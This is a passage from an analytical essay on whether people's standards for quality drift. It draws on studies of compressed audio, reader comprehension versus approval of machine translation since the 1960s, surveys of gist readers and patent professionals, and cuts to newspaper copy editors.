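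People who worry about falling standards would expect this kind of change, but the test can't show that it happened. Berger asked different students each year, so it's possible that no individual's taste changed. Liking sizzle may also be preference drift rather than a lower standard, just as people can like the crackle of vinyl records and still be demanding about music.

Sean Olive, a researcher at the audio company Harman, ran controlled tests with 18 high-school and 40 college students. In *Some New Evidence That Teenagers and College Students May Prefer Accurate Sound Reproduction* (2012), he reports that the students preferred CD-quality sound to MP3s at 128 kilobits per second in 70% of trials. They also preferred the most accurate of four loudspeakers. Harman had a commercial interest in the result, but the comparison was far better controlled than Berger's.

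The remaining 30% could come from guessing rather than a taste for compression. If students heard the difference in 40% of trials and always chose the CD version then, and guessed in the other 60%, they would choose the CD version 70% of the time. Students with more experience of critical listening did better, which suggests that some of the others had trouble hearing the difference.

Olive tested each group at one point in time, so he can't rule out that an earlier generation would have chosen the CD version even more often. But his students, who had grown up with MP3s, still usually chose the CD version when they could compare the two directly. Many of them presumably went back to compressed files afterwards, because those were cheap, convenient and good enough for listening on the bus.

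## Reading tests: what readers accept and what they understand

Olive's students could hear the compressed recording and the CD version one after the other. People who read a translation because they don't know the original language usually have nothing to compare it with, so they may approve of it without knowing whether it is accurate. Some researchers have therefore measured approval and understanding separately, by asking readers what they think of a text and then testing whether they can answer questions about it or follow its instructions.

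### Early tests of machine translation

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, published a sceptical report on machine translation. Its chapter *The Present State of Machine Translation* (National Academies) cites a reading test on Russian physics articles. Readers of raw machine translation were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their "comprehension level" was 29% lower.

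*Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents* (Orr and Small, 1967) gives the full results, which show that the 29% figure is the drop in correct answers per ten minutes. It combines accuracy with speed, so it doesn't mean that readers understood 29% less. They answered 75.6% of the physics questions correctly with raw machine translation and 83.6% with a human translation.

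The test involved 384 graduate students in physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering. Each read some articles in a human translation, some in raw machine translation and some after post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine's output. In physics, accuracy was 10% lower with raw machine translation than with human translation, and post-editing recovered about two-thirds of that loss. The students had the text in front of them while they answered, and had to guess when they didn't know. With four options per question, someone who understood nothing would get a quarter right by guessing. Correcting for this raises the loss in physics to about 14%.

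That is a modest loss for such bad prose. ALPAC printed a sample of the Air Force's output in which the cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics". The students apparently worked out most of what they needed, but took 27% longer to do it. ALPAC's 21% is the same result expressed as a loss of speed. Orr and Small did not ask whether the students found the translations acceptable, so the test measures delivered quality but not approval.

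Sinaiko and Klare (1972), in *Further Experiments in Language Translation*, measured both. They gave 168 Vietnamese student pilots passages from an American flying manual, either in English or in one of three Vietnamese versions. The pilots answered questions and rated the clarity of the text from 1 to 9. In this table, the best result on each measure counts as 100:

| Version | Correct answers | Clarity rating |
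|---|---|---|
| English original | 100 | 100 |
| Human translation | 96.5 | 90.1 |
| Post-edited machine translation | 79.8 | 98.9 |
| Raw machine translation | 59.7 | 77.8 |

Readers of raw machine translation answered 38% fewer questions correctly than readers of the human translation, a much larger loss than in the Russian test. Most of the loss came from the most technical passage. The machine translation's clarity ratings were only 14% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The post-edited version scored slightly higher than the human translation on clarity, possibly by chance, but its readers understood significantly less.

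The clarity ratings alone gave no reason to prefer the human translation to the post-edited one, but they were poor data. Some pilots ticked several points on the scale or none, and some who scored zero on the questions rated the passage as very clear. Sinaiko and Klare blamed the pilots' unfamiliarity with rating scales, which is a likelier explanation than that the pilots were content with text they couldn't understand.

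### Following translated instructions

Castilho and O'Brien (2017), in *Acceptability of machine-translated content*, tested whether people could act on what they read. They asked 63 speakers of German, Chinese and Japanese to carry out six tasks in a spreadsheet program, using help articles machine-translated from English. In each language, one group used the raw output and the other used a lightly post-edited version, in which editors had corrected grammar and terminology but not style. Neither group knew that the articles were translations.

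| Language | Tasks completed, raw | Tasks completed, edited | Satisfaction (1–5), raw | Satisfaction (1–5), edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.19 | 5.08 | 1.63 | 2.00 |
| Chinese | 2.86 | 3.70 | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| Japanese | 3.12 | 3.87 | 2.08 | 2.67 |

Across the three languages, people completed 3.05 tasks with the raw version and 4.21 with the edited one. Satisfaction did not differ significantly in any of the languages, even though the researchers used a lenient cut-off of 10% instead of the usual 5%. A company that compared the versions on satisfaction alone might have decided that editing was not worth the money.

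Users may have been happier with the edited version. Satisfaction with it was a little higher in all three languages, and each group had only about 7 to 14 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. People who had failed half their tasks rated the instructions about 2 out of 5, so high approval did not conceal poor quality here.

On other questions, users rated the edited instructions as more usable, comprehensible and effective, with an average of 2.75 against 2.42 for the raw version. German and Chinese users of the raw version were significantly more likely to say they would rather have had the English original. Thinking about an alternative seems to have led users to report dissatisfaction that they didn't report when asked the general question.

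Castilho and O'Brien also asked 18 professional reviewers whether they would be satisfied to see each sentence published. On a three-point scale, their answers averaged 1.29 for the raw version and 2.14 for the edited one. But the reviewers were judging whether the sentences were fit to publish, and a sentence that isn't can still be good enough to help someone insert a pie chart.

Satisfaction can also differ when performance does not. *Is machine translation a dim technology for its users?* (Kasperė and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Guerberof Arenas and colleagues in which 79 people worked from a human translation, a machine translation or the English original. The number of tasks they completed did not differ significantly between versions, but their speed and satisfaction did. Users may be rating how much effort a text takes as well as whether it works.

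### What ordinary readers notice

If ordinary readers are more tolerant than professionals, they may be missing the faults or may mind them less. To find out which, Kasperė and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 11 translators and language editors and 19 ordinary users as they read a recipe that Google Translate had put into Lithuanian. They compared how long each group looked at 12 spots with errors and 12 without.

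Both groups looked longer at the errors. Professionals spent 12.6% of their time on them and ordinary users 11.7%, a difference that was not significant. Ordinary users therefore seem to have hesitated at many of the same places, though a reader can hesitate over a phrase without knowing that it is wrong.

The ordinary users were more satisfied with the recipe than the professionals, scoring 5.8 against 3.5 on a scale from 3 to 15, but both scores were well below the midpoint of 9. The paper reports two inconsistent tests of this difference, one highly significant and the other not. It also reports that professionals understood the recipe better, but the medians it gives indicate the opposite. The study is too small and too unclear to establish whether ordinary readers miss faults or notice and accept them.

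### Smooth errors and clumsy ones

A mistranslation is harder to notice when it reads smoothly, because no clumsy wording signals that something may be wrong. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) tested how clumsy translations and smooth but inaccurate ones affect readers' trust. In the study, 89 Americans read five machine translations of news, one at a time. For each, they rated their trust in the system, then saw a human translation of the same passage and could revise their rating.

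Three groups of participants saw the same translations except for the fourth. One group saw a good translation, another saw a clumsy one, and the last saw one that was fluent but misleading. The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one lowered it by 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw the good translation. Participants trusted the misleading translation no less after they saw the human version, even though the two had different meanings.

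Participants may not have minded being misled, or they may not have realized it. Martindale and Carpuat checked that they had understood the machine translation, but not that they had understood the correction. The study also used only one example of each kind of error. The clumsy passage was so hard to follow that half of its otherwise accurate readers got its meaning wrong, so readers had good reason to trust it less.

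Readers who had seen a clumsy translation regained their trust as soon as they saw another good one. Their trust seems to be a prediction that they revise with each translation, so it is weak evidence of the lowest quality they would accept.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave readers a task in which translation errors could lead them to a wrong answer. At a language museum in Washington, D.C., 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, visitors saw a Spanish message with an English translation, judged the translation, and chose which of two pictures showed the place described. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

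The translations in the first and last rounds were correct. In the middle two, each visitor met one of three types of error:

- **Clumsy but harmless.** A message about looking at a string instrument became "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase."
- **Inaccurate but harmless.** The translation changed the meaning, but not in a way that affected the choice of picture.
- **Inaccurate and harmful.** A message about stepping on letters and signs became an instruction to write them, which pointed visitors to a wall of handwritten notes instead of a decorated floor.

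Visitors with good Spanish noticed all three types of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the inaccuracies. Those with no Spanish did not reliably notice any of them, even faults that other English speakers had spotted from the English alone. But only 63 visitors had no Spanish, about 20 for each type of error, so the study may have missed a weak ability to tell good from bad.

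When the error was harmful, visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often, while those with good Spanish did as well as usual. The less proficient visitors weren't especially confident in their choices. Xiao and colleagues conclude that they relied on the translation because they couldn't assess it and had no other information to use. These visitors relied on the translation too much, but without having a low standard. Many visitors who saw harmful errors tried comparing the English with the Spanish, but this didn't help those who couldn't read Spanish well.

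At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 after harmless inaccuracies, 2.90 after harmful ones and 2.81 after clumsy English. Experiencing the consequences of an error seems to have made some people slightly more wary. Visitors who saw clumsy but harmless English were at least as reluctant to use the translator again as those whom errors had sent to the wrong place. Xiao and colleagues asked the question only once, so the result compares groups and does not show whether anyone changed their mind.

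*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, a review by Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, reports that some people check a text in a language they don't know by running it through several translation tools and comparing the results. This gives them something to check each translation against, but the check is weak if the tools make the same mistakes.

### Trained and untrained readers of AI prose

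Trained and untrained readers disagree about fiction, even though they can see everything they are meant to judge and no hidden original could prove them wrong. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), AI models and graduates of American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Twenty-eight readers with creative-writing training and 516 college-educated members of the public compared the passages in pairs, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

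Some of the AI passages came from ordinary commercial models given instructions and examples. The others came from a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on one author's complete works.

| Readers | AI model | Odds ratio for writing quality | AI passage chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompted only | 0.13 | about 27% |
| General | Prompted only | 1.82 | about 57% |
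| Trained | Fine-tuned on the author | 1.87 | 58% |
| General | Fine-tuned on the author | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passage. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which makes the preference look more dramatic than the percentages do. If readers choose the AI passage 70% of the time, its odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the human passage's odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the ratio is about 5.4. The percentages for prompted models in the table come from reversing this calculation.

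Trained readers rejected the prompted models' writing about three times out of four. General readers slightly preferred it on average, but their tastes varied widely. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about the quality of these passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

If trained readers made up less than about a quarter of a mixed audience, the prompted AI would win a majority of comparisons. With a larger share of trained readers, the human writers would win.

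The trained readers are not a neutral measure of quality either. They wrote the human passages in the study, and although none judged their own work, they may have favoured the kind of writing their programmes teach. The prompted models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all several generations old, so the 27% is weak evidence of how trained readers would rate a current model.

Fine-tuning made the AI passages more popular with both groups, so a developer can please experts without displeasing everyone else. The researchers had trained the model on published books, an outside reference, rather than on readers' ratings. Before fine-tuning, clichés explained some of the trained readers' dislike of recognizably AI-written passages, but they had no significant effect afterward.

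In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) analysed 101 people's judgements of 1,471 stories and estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as sentence length, coherence and changes in emotion. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, cared more about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes and emotions developed.

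That fits the split between trained and general readers, but the data came from five earlier studies, each of which used only one type of reader. The critics and lay readers judged different stories on different scales, which may explain some of the difference between their judgments. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by having both groups judge passages from the same set.

### Tuning on ordinary readers' approval

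Suppose a developer has two versions of a translation system and scores each from 0 to 10 on fluency and accuracy. Ordinary readers give fluency 80% of the weight in their ratings and accuracy 20%, because they can mostly see only fluency. Professional translators give fluency 30% and accuracy 70%. Both groups reject anything they rate below 7.

| Version | Fluency | Accuracy | Ordinary readers' rating | Translators' rating |
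|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 8.4 | 6.9 |

Ordinary readers refuse version A and accept version B, and translators do the reverse. If the developer tunes on ordinary readers' approval, version B replaces version A. Ordinary readers' rating rises from 6.6 to 8.4, while the translators' rating falls below 7, the minimum both groups accept. Neither group changes that minimum or how it weighs the features.

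A developer who counts every user equally will usually follow ordinary readers. Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97% of people who use machine translation are not professional translators. Tuning makes this worse if it also teaches the system to hide its errors, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Whether ordinary readers have lost anything depends on why they give accuracy so little weight. If a reader would reject version B after seeing its mistakes, there is a proxy gap, and she is getting less than she wants. This is probably true of a mistranslated dosage or contract. If she sees the mistakes and still prefers version B, she and the translators want different things. Many disagreements about fiction are probably like this, since a reader may still like a phrase after learning that it is a cliché.

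Researchers could distinguish the two by marking the faults and asking readers again. Martindale and Carpuat came closest to this by showing a human translation after each machine translation, but they left readers to find the discrepancy themselves.

### Comparing tests across the decades

The old error rates no longer describe the systems people use. *Translation by Computer* (Sinaiko, 1971), a letter to *Science*, compared two generations of the US Air Force's Russian translation system on the same paper. The 1964 version left 1.2% of the words untranslated and the 1971 version left 2.3%. An editor changed about 35% of the newer version's English words. Current systems leave very little untranslated. The accuracy losses measured by Orr and Small, and by Sinaiko and Klare, are also historical.

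A more recent figure comes from Martindale and Carpuat, who counted 434 fluent but misleading segments (0.99%) among 43,911 from systems entered in a 2016 translation competition. Developers have since replaced those systems, first with neural models and then increasingly with general-purpose language models, so this figure also doesn't show how often users are misled today.

Machine translations are still hard for readers to check, and better fluency may have made checking harder. Readers in the 1960s could easily tell that a machine had produced the text. As clumsy sentences become rare, readers lose their most reliable reason for suspicion. Approval could then rise faster than accuracy, even while both improve.

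Comparing these tests can't establish whether readers have become easier to please since the 1960s, because the readers, texts, questions and rating scales all changed from test to test. Each test can show that approval and understanding diverged on one occasion, or that two groups judged differently. None included a follow-up with the same readers months later.

Researchers could partly test this by giving today's physics students some of the raw translations from the 1960s, with the same questions, and also asking whether they would accept them. Students who are used to fluent output might well reject a translation that mentions "cages of different fabrics". But there are no acceptance ratings from the original students for comparison, and even if there were, any difference would be between generations.

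A test that returned to the same readers would have to allow for practice. Orr and Small suspected that people could get better at reading raw machine translation. In their four- to eight-hour pilot sessions, students worked faster as the day went on and became slightly less accurate, but generally gave more correct answers per ten minutes. The changes were only about 1% to 2%, and the sessions were too short to show what months of practice would do. Orr and Small suggested that training readers might be cheaper than paying editors.

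## Surveys and field studies of people who read for gist

In 1964, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee began running a Russian-to-English machine translation system from Georgetown University. For years, its scientists read the raw output for gist, or main content, to follow Soviet work in their fields. Surveys and interviews with such readers lack the controls of a reading test, but they are better evidence of what people accept in practice and what they do when a passage looks wrong, because these readers need the information for their own purposes.

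### The Oak Ridge scientists

*Computerized Russian Translation at ORNL* (1977), by Jordan, Brown and Hutton, who worked on the system, reports that over 90% of respondents rated translations in their own specialty "good" or "acceptable". The figure comes from a 1973 report by Bozena Dostert on ten years of use at Oak Ridge and at a European research centre in Ispra, Italy. Of her 58 respondents, 92.4% chose one of those two ratings. Her 1979 chapter, published under the name Henisz-Dostert, has almost the same title as the report and the same main finding about subject knowledge. It almost certainly describes the same survey, so these publications shouldn't count as separate evidence that users were satisfied.

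The 92.4% is also less impressive than it sounds. Van Slype (1979), in a review of ways to evaluate machine translation, lists Dostert's three options as good, acceptable and poor. The figure therefore combines people who admired the translations with people who found them barely tolerable, and shows only that few called them poor.

Users were willing to give up quality for speed. If a human translation took three times as long, 87% preferred machine translation. Gerrard (1976), in *Regular Use of Machine Translation of Russian at Oak Ridge National Laboratory*, reports the same 87% as a general preference for machine over human translation. Leaving out the longer wait makes it sound as if scientists thought the machine translated better.

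Price doesn't seem to explain the preference. Gerrard, who headed the laboratory's language services, charged $3 per hundred words for machine translation and paid human translators about the same. But she could return a machine translation the next day, while a human translation could take days or weeks. If prices were similar when Dostert did her survey, most of these scientists would have chosen the worse translation because it came sooner.

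Dostert also asked whether readers could get used to the style of machine translation, and how often they could correct it in their heads. Gerrard writes that learning to read "Machinese" seemed to cause no particular problems. This could equally mean that readers came to expect less or that they became more skilled. Uncorrected output could contain "vitamin and" for "vitamin A", or "floor" for "sex" in a biology article. A biologist who has seen "floor" a few times will read it as "sex" with little effort, but she may still object as strongly as ever to an error that makes her misunderstand the results.

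When users complained, Gerrard could usually get a favourable comment by explaining the system's limitations. One man was disturbed to find "descendents" where he expected "progeny". After she told him that the dictionary used the most generally applicable meanings and that he would still understand the word, he sent her another article to translate. Kocielnik and colleagues got a similar result when they prepared people for an email assistant's mistakes. In both cases acceptance rose although the output was no better, and users' more realistic expectations are enough to explain the rise.

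### Repairing a translation while reading it

Oak Ridge did not provide human post-editing for readers who knew the subject because, as Jordan and colleagues put it, "they do the post-editing themselves". Dostert's respondents considered familiarity with the subject the most important factor in understanding the translations.

The translator Veronica Lawson gives an everyday example of such repair in *Practice makes less imperfect* (1989). A car-park notice in Cornwall had lost more than half its letters, but she knew at once that it was a question about whether she had paid and displayed her ticket, because she knew how such car parks worked and didn't want a fine.

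Around 1980, Lawson tested machine translation of patents for the European Commission. She thought the quality was very low, but the patent attorneys and research chemists who evaluated the output were more lenient. She attributed this to their knowing exactly what they needed from a text, whereas a translator has to satisfy unknown readers with unknown needs. She also warned that evaluators may be too enthusiastic because they are surprised that a machine can produce anything helpful. That kind of leniency should fade as people get used to the technology, so experience could also make users stricter.

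Nurminen (2019), in *Decision-making, Risk, and Gist Machine Translation in the Work of Patent Professionals*, interviewed nine people in Scandinavia who regularly read machine-translated patents, mostly from Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They had worked with patents for 17 years on average. When a passage looked wrong, they had several ways to work out what it meant:

- They checked the drawings and chemical formulas in the original document.
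- They ran the text through a second system, often one provided by the patent office of the country it came from.
- They asked colleagues in that country who worked more closely with the inventors.
- They used their knowledge of how patents are structured and, for some European languages, what they knew of the original language.

Nurminen's 2021 doctoral thesis draws on this work and three other settings to identify eleven influences on how people use and receive raw machine translation. Three are the reader's knowledge of the languages, familiarity with the kind of text, and understanding of what machine translation can do. Four are things readers do, such as comparing several systems or rewording the input to get better output. The other four are part of the reader's surroundings, including whether colleagues regard machine translation as legitimate and whether risk is acceptable in the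 work.

All eleven can change while the translation stays the same. For example, a patent office might add a second translation tool, or a reader might learn some German. Either could make the reader more willing to accept a rough translation without lowering her standard for understanding it.

In the thesis's survey of people who used one online translation tool, 83% had some understanding of the language they were translating from, so they could do some checking, though perhaps not enough. In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed inaccuracies.

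In *Is machine translation gisting translation?* (2025), Nurminen argues that people who read for gist take over tasks and responsibilities that a professional translator would normally handle. A reader who compares two versions, checks a diagram and settles on a meaning has done part of the translator's job, so accepting the raw text partly means being willing to do that work. She may need to understand the document just as well as before, and may take longer to get there, as Orr and Small's students did.

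A company may then mistake its readers' growing skill for better software, and a new user without that skill will get less out of the same text.

### When patent professionals pay for a human translation

Nurminen's interviewees used raw machine translation mainly to decide whether a foreign patent was relevant to their work. One estimated that about nine in ten such reviews ended in rejection. They also used it to choose which pending applications to monitor, since applications often change before approval, which could soon make an early human translation out of date.

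They paid for human translation when a mistake could be expensive, such as in an infringement dispute or when deciding whether a company could safely launch a product. They agreed that nobody should use raw machine translation to file a patent application. One said, "For information purposes, it's fine. For use as a legal text, no."

Nurminen describes these choices as risk assessment. A simple formula shows how one could work. If a human translation would remove the risk of a misreading, it is worth buying when

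p × L > C

where p is the chance that the machine translation misleads the reader on a point that matters, L is the loss that would follow, and C is the cost of the human translation.

Suppose a reader can pay €1,000 for a human translation or use a machine translation that misleads her 2% of the time. If a mistake would cost €5,000, the expected loss is €100, so she should rely on the machine. If it could lead to a €2 million lawsuit, the expected loss is €40,000, and she should pay for the human translation. The break-even point is a mistake that costs €50,000.

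If better software reduces the chance of a misleading error to 1%, the break-even point rises to €100,000. She will order fewer human translations, which might make her look less careful, but the largest expected loss she accepts to save €1,000 is still €1,000. Her standard would have fallen only if she accepted larger expected losses for the same saving.

The calculation works only if she has a reasonable idea of p, and her daily work may give her a poor one. If she wrongly rejects a relevant patent, she may never learn of the mistake. One interviewee said that most mistakes in the work happen because someone overlooks a relevant patent, though machine translation isn't always to blame. Suppose a reader rejects 900 documents, nine of them wrongly. If only one of the nine ever causes trouble, she will probably think she makes fewer mistakes than she does. She could then rely too much on machine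 translation even though she is as unwilling as ever to miss a relevant patent.

The patent system catches some of these errors. Examination usually takes more than two years, during which examiners and applicants question each other's readings, and competitors can point to documents that everyone else missed. One interviewee described a dispute in which the examiner relied on Google Translate and the applicant on the European Patent Office's tool. The applicant used its translation to show that the examiner's contained a mistake, although nobody on either side understood Japanese. Comparing the two translations was still a much weaker check than asking a person who could read the original.

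Nurminen interviewed only nine people, all in one region and most of them very experienced, and she did not follow them over time. They seem careful, and their rules make sense. Her study shows that people can hold different standards for different tasks, but the standard for routine screening could have fallen over the years while the standard for lawsuits stayed the same.

### Casual users in Britain

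Most people who use machine translation have less at stake. *Machine translation in society* (Nunes Vieira, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,200 adults in the United Kingdom in July 2019, before general-purpose language models became common translation tools. The sample matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity, but was better educated. Of the respondents, 911 said they had used machine translation.

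About 80% of these users had used it for leisure, 28% for work and 23% for study. The most common situation was reading a text in another language (68%), and 41% had used it for play or out of curiosity. Only 19 people, or 2%, had used it in an emergency or another situation they considered serious, such as at a hospital or a police station.

Nearly 93% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied. Asked why they used machine translation, 77% said it served their purpose well and they wanted to use it, while 23% said they had no better alternative. If these answers are accurate, a lack of alternatives explains only a minority of the use.

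Some users knowingly accepted flaws. About 15% described machine translation as often inaccurate, but only 6% were dissatisfied with it. At least 8% of users were therefore satisfied with a tool they considered inaccurate, even if everyone who was dissatisfied, undecided or gave no answer also called it inaccurate. One person who wanted to know what Facebook friends were posting needed only "a rough translation".

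But when Nunes Vieira and colleagues asked people to describe the ideal automatic translator of the future, the most common request was for better quality, and some wanted it to be "flawless". To explain the apparent contradiction, the researchers suggest that people rated their satisfaction based on what they had used the tool for, usually something unimportant, but described the ideal without any particular purpose in mind.

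The explanation is convincing, though asking people about an ideal translator encourages them to ask for perfection. It also fits the distinction Zeithaml and colleagues draw between the service customers hope for and the service they will accept. The British answers suggest that people still hoped for excellent translations. They don't show whether the minimum people would accept had changed, because someone can keep wanting perfection while accepting more and more mistakes.

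For many of these users, the realistic alternative was no translation. One said they would not have paid to get the information. Others compared the software with asking a bilingual acquaintance and preferred the software because it was private or spared them embarrassment. Users like these can prefer the software even if they think a person would translate better.

The few serious cases are more troubling. A health worker used Google Translate to explain medication to a Polish patient and ask about her pain, because nobody else on the ward spoke Polish. A border officer used machine translation at work because it was quick. Both said this carried no risk. A third person used it to explain the rights of patients detained under mental health law, and later learned from an interpreter that the written information was "almost unintelligible".

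The third person did see the risk, perhaps because an interpreter had checked the text. The health worker believed the software had conveyed the information accurately and apparently had no one to tell her otherwise, so her confidence isn't evidence of a low standard.

### Expectations before and after seeing the output

Unlike these surveys, *User expectations towards machine translation* (Heinisch and Lušicky, 2019) recorded what people expected before they read a translation. The participants, 47 translation students in Vienna, read an English newspaper excerpt and predicted how good its machine translation into German would be. They then read the translation, marked and corrected its errors, and graded it. They repeated the exercise with a second excerpt.

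| Grade | First text, predicted | First text, actual | Second text, predicted | Second text, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory or better | 44% | 32% | 19% | about 15% |
| Sufficient | 49% | 40% | 55% | 49% |
| Useless | 6% | 28% | 26% | 36% |

The share of students who predicted a useless translation rose from 6% to 26% after they had graded a first translation, close to the 28% who had called that first one useless. Their forecasts thus moved almost all the way to their experience in one round, which corresponds to an adjustment rate of about 0.9 in the adaptive expectations formula. However, the students read the second English text before making their prediction and may have thought it harder to translate.

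The students expected less of the second translation, but even more of them called it useless. If satisfaction were quality minus expectation, their lower expectations should have made them more generous. The second translation may have been worse, so this is only weak evidence that their standard stayed the same while their expectations fell. Marking every error probably helped keep them strict, and most gist readers never do that.

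Of the same students, 51% would use machine translation only for gist for private purposes, while 53% expected it to give them a draft they could correct for their studies. Heinisch and Lušicky suggest that accuracy and fluency may matter less to students when they only want the main content.

### Who the surveys leave out

Surveys of current users overstate satisfaction if unhappy people have already left. Gerrard mentions a few "die-hards" at Oak Ridge whose requests did not go through the machine. Apart from these, computer output had met about 75% of the research scientists' need for Russian translations. The rest were mostly articles that were hard to read because of poor printing or copying, or articles full of equations and symbols. Few people who asked for translations therefore seem to have refused computer output, but her account would not include scientists who had stopped asking.

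Dostert's survey had only 58 respondents, so a small number of missing people would change the result a lot. About 54 of the 58 called the translations good or acceptable. If another 20 people had tried the service, disliked it and not been surveyed, approval among everyone who had tried it would have been 69%.

Approval can also rise over time because dissatisfied users leave. If a service starts with 60 users who approve and 40 who don't, and half of the dissatisfied users leave each year while nobody joins, approval rises from 60% to 75% after one year, 86% after two and 92% after three, although nobody has changed their mind.

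People quitting is less of a problem in the British survey, because Nunes Vieira and colleagues counted anyone who had ever used machine translation, including those who had tried it and given up. Those people should have been in the sample, so quitting can't explain most of the 93%.

Nunes Vieira and colleagues contrast their results with those of Robertson and colleagues, who surveyed 119 frequent users of machine translation in 2021 and found them inclined to criticize its quality. If people became less demanding the more they used it, frequent users should have been the most satisfied. But many of these users were students, and may have needed more accurate translations than someone reading a friend's post. They may also have seen more mistakes.

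### A lower standard or a sensible choice

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. Slocum (1984) writes that Bar-Hillel, the most famous critic of machine translation, eventually conceded that only users could define high quality, by their own standards and for each situation. Jordan and colleagues quote him as later calling the user "the first and final judge" of machine translation and saying that the user must decide how much quality to give up for speed.

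On this view, it is reasonable for an Oak Ridge chemist to take a clumsy translation tomorrow over a good one next week, and for a patent attorney to pay for a translator only when a mistake would be expensive. Their tolerance for poor translation depends on what they need the text for, which would be hard to explain if years of poor translations had made them stop caring about quality.

The argument is weaker when readers don't know what they are giving up. The chemist can decide to put up with an awkward sentence, but not with a reversed meaning he hasn't noticed. He will catch some of these errors because he knows chemistry, but someone reading a foreign medical leaflet may not know enough to catch any.

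A scientist could have chosen speed for good reasons in 1964 and still have let their standard drift, tolerating more errors by 1973 for the same kind of reading. Researchers could have tested for this by asking the same scientists in both years how long they would wait for a human translation of the same article. If they would have waited two weeks in 1964 but only two days in 1973, although their work was no more urgent and they understood the machine translation no better, their standard had probably fallen.

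The alternatives available to readers can change too. Nunes Vieira and colleagues list pressure on public-sector funding among the possible causes of machine translation misuse. Suppose nurses start using a phone to translate simple questions for which nobody would have called an interpreter. A hospital manager sees that the phone is popular and cuts the interpreting budget. The next nurse who needs to explain a dangerous drug may then have only the phone, which may well be better than saying nothing. The patient gets a worse translation than she would have had before the cut, although neither she nor the nurse has come to expect less.

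## Editing standards in newspapers and translation

Like the hospital manager who cuts interpreters, American newspapers have saved money by cutting copy editors, who check stories for mistakes in fact, grammar and style before publication and often write the headlines. There is good evidence that checking got worse at several papers. It is less clear whether standards also fell among the managers who made the cuts, the journalists who stayed or the readers.

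### The copy-desk cuts

An incoming president of the American Copy Editors Society wrote in Poynter (2016), a journalism institute's news site, that newspapers had half as many copy editors as in 2007. The industry's annual survey, tabulated in the American Press Institute's *How many men and women were in each newsroom job over time?*, shows a smaller fall:

| Job | 2007 | 2011 | 2015 | Change, 2007–2011 |
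|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and layout editors | 11,159 | 7,996 | 6,967 | −28% |
| Reporters | 24,286 | 18,523 | 15,155 | −24% |
| All newsroom staff | 55,045 | 41,608 | 32,875 | −24% |

The survey changed its categories in 2012, and the copy-editing group grew by 870 that year while newsrooms as a whole shrank. The 2015 figure therefore probably includes producers and designers whom the earlier figures left out, and the number of copy editors alone may have fallen by more than the 38% it implies. Other figures seem to exaggerate the loss. Beaujon (2013) compares 10,676 copy editors in 2002 with 5,675 in 2012, but the fuller count for 2012 is 8,866. Newspaper chains had also moved copy editing to off-site centres, where the survey's organizers tried and failed to count the staff (Poynter 2016). The comparison up to 2011 is the safest, and it shows the number of copy editors falling only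 slightly faster than the number of reporters.

Many newspapers also posted stories online without the checks they used in print. Russial (2009), in *Copy Editing Not Great Priority for Online Stories*, surveyed 210 newspapers, of which 155 responded. About half always copy edited their online stories, and more than 15% never did. The most common reason for skipping it was that editing would delay posting, followed by a shortage of staff, according to a summary by Editing Research (2021). In a survey of 665 consumer magazines described in Adweek's *CJR Study*, 11% did no copy editing online and another 48% did it less rigorously than in print.

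One publisher could hold different standards for print and the web, which makes some sense because an editor can fix a web page after posting it but cannot fix a printed one. In *The Quality-Control Quandary* (Stepp, 2009), a web producer at the St. Louis Post-Dispatch says that online "we are forgiven for mistakes".

The paper had cut its copy editors from more than 40 to about 21. Frank Reust, one of those who remained, said that each reduction felt like too much at first, but that two months later people thought they could handle it. This sounds like the bank employees whose idea of the proper time per order fell under pressure and did not recover. But Reust also complained that headlines got less thought and that time for good writing had almost vanished. He would have been less likely to notice these losses if his own standard had fallen.

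### The New York Times

In 2017 the New York Times closed its separate copy desk of more than 100 people. Most stories had gone through three or four readings before publication. Under the new system, two editors on the same desk handled each story, and the second might have no copy-editing experience. An internal report had called for less "low-value editing". The copy editors replied, in a letter published by Poynter (2017), that 50 to 55 people could not realistically deliver the same quality as over 100. The paper's top editors insisted in a memo, also published by Poynter (2017), that they were closing the desk but not abolishing copy editing. Thirty-two copy editors took buyouts and the paper laid off one more.

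Quality probably suffered. Mike Abrams, the paper's senior editor for editing standards, told The Ringer (2020), a sports and culture site, that losing the desks "diminished our quality control capabilities" but freed money for other things. Jason Bailey, one of the last copy editors the desk had hired, said the paper accepted slightly less clean copy in exchange for speed, since Google rewards the first outlet to post a story.

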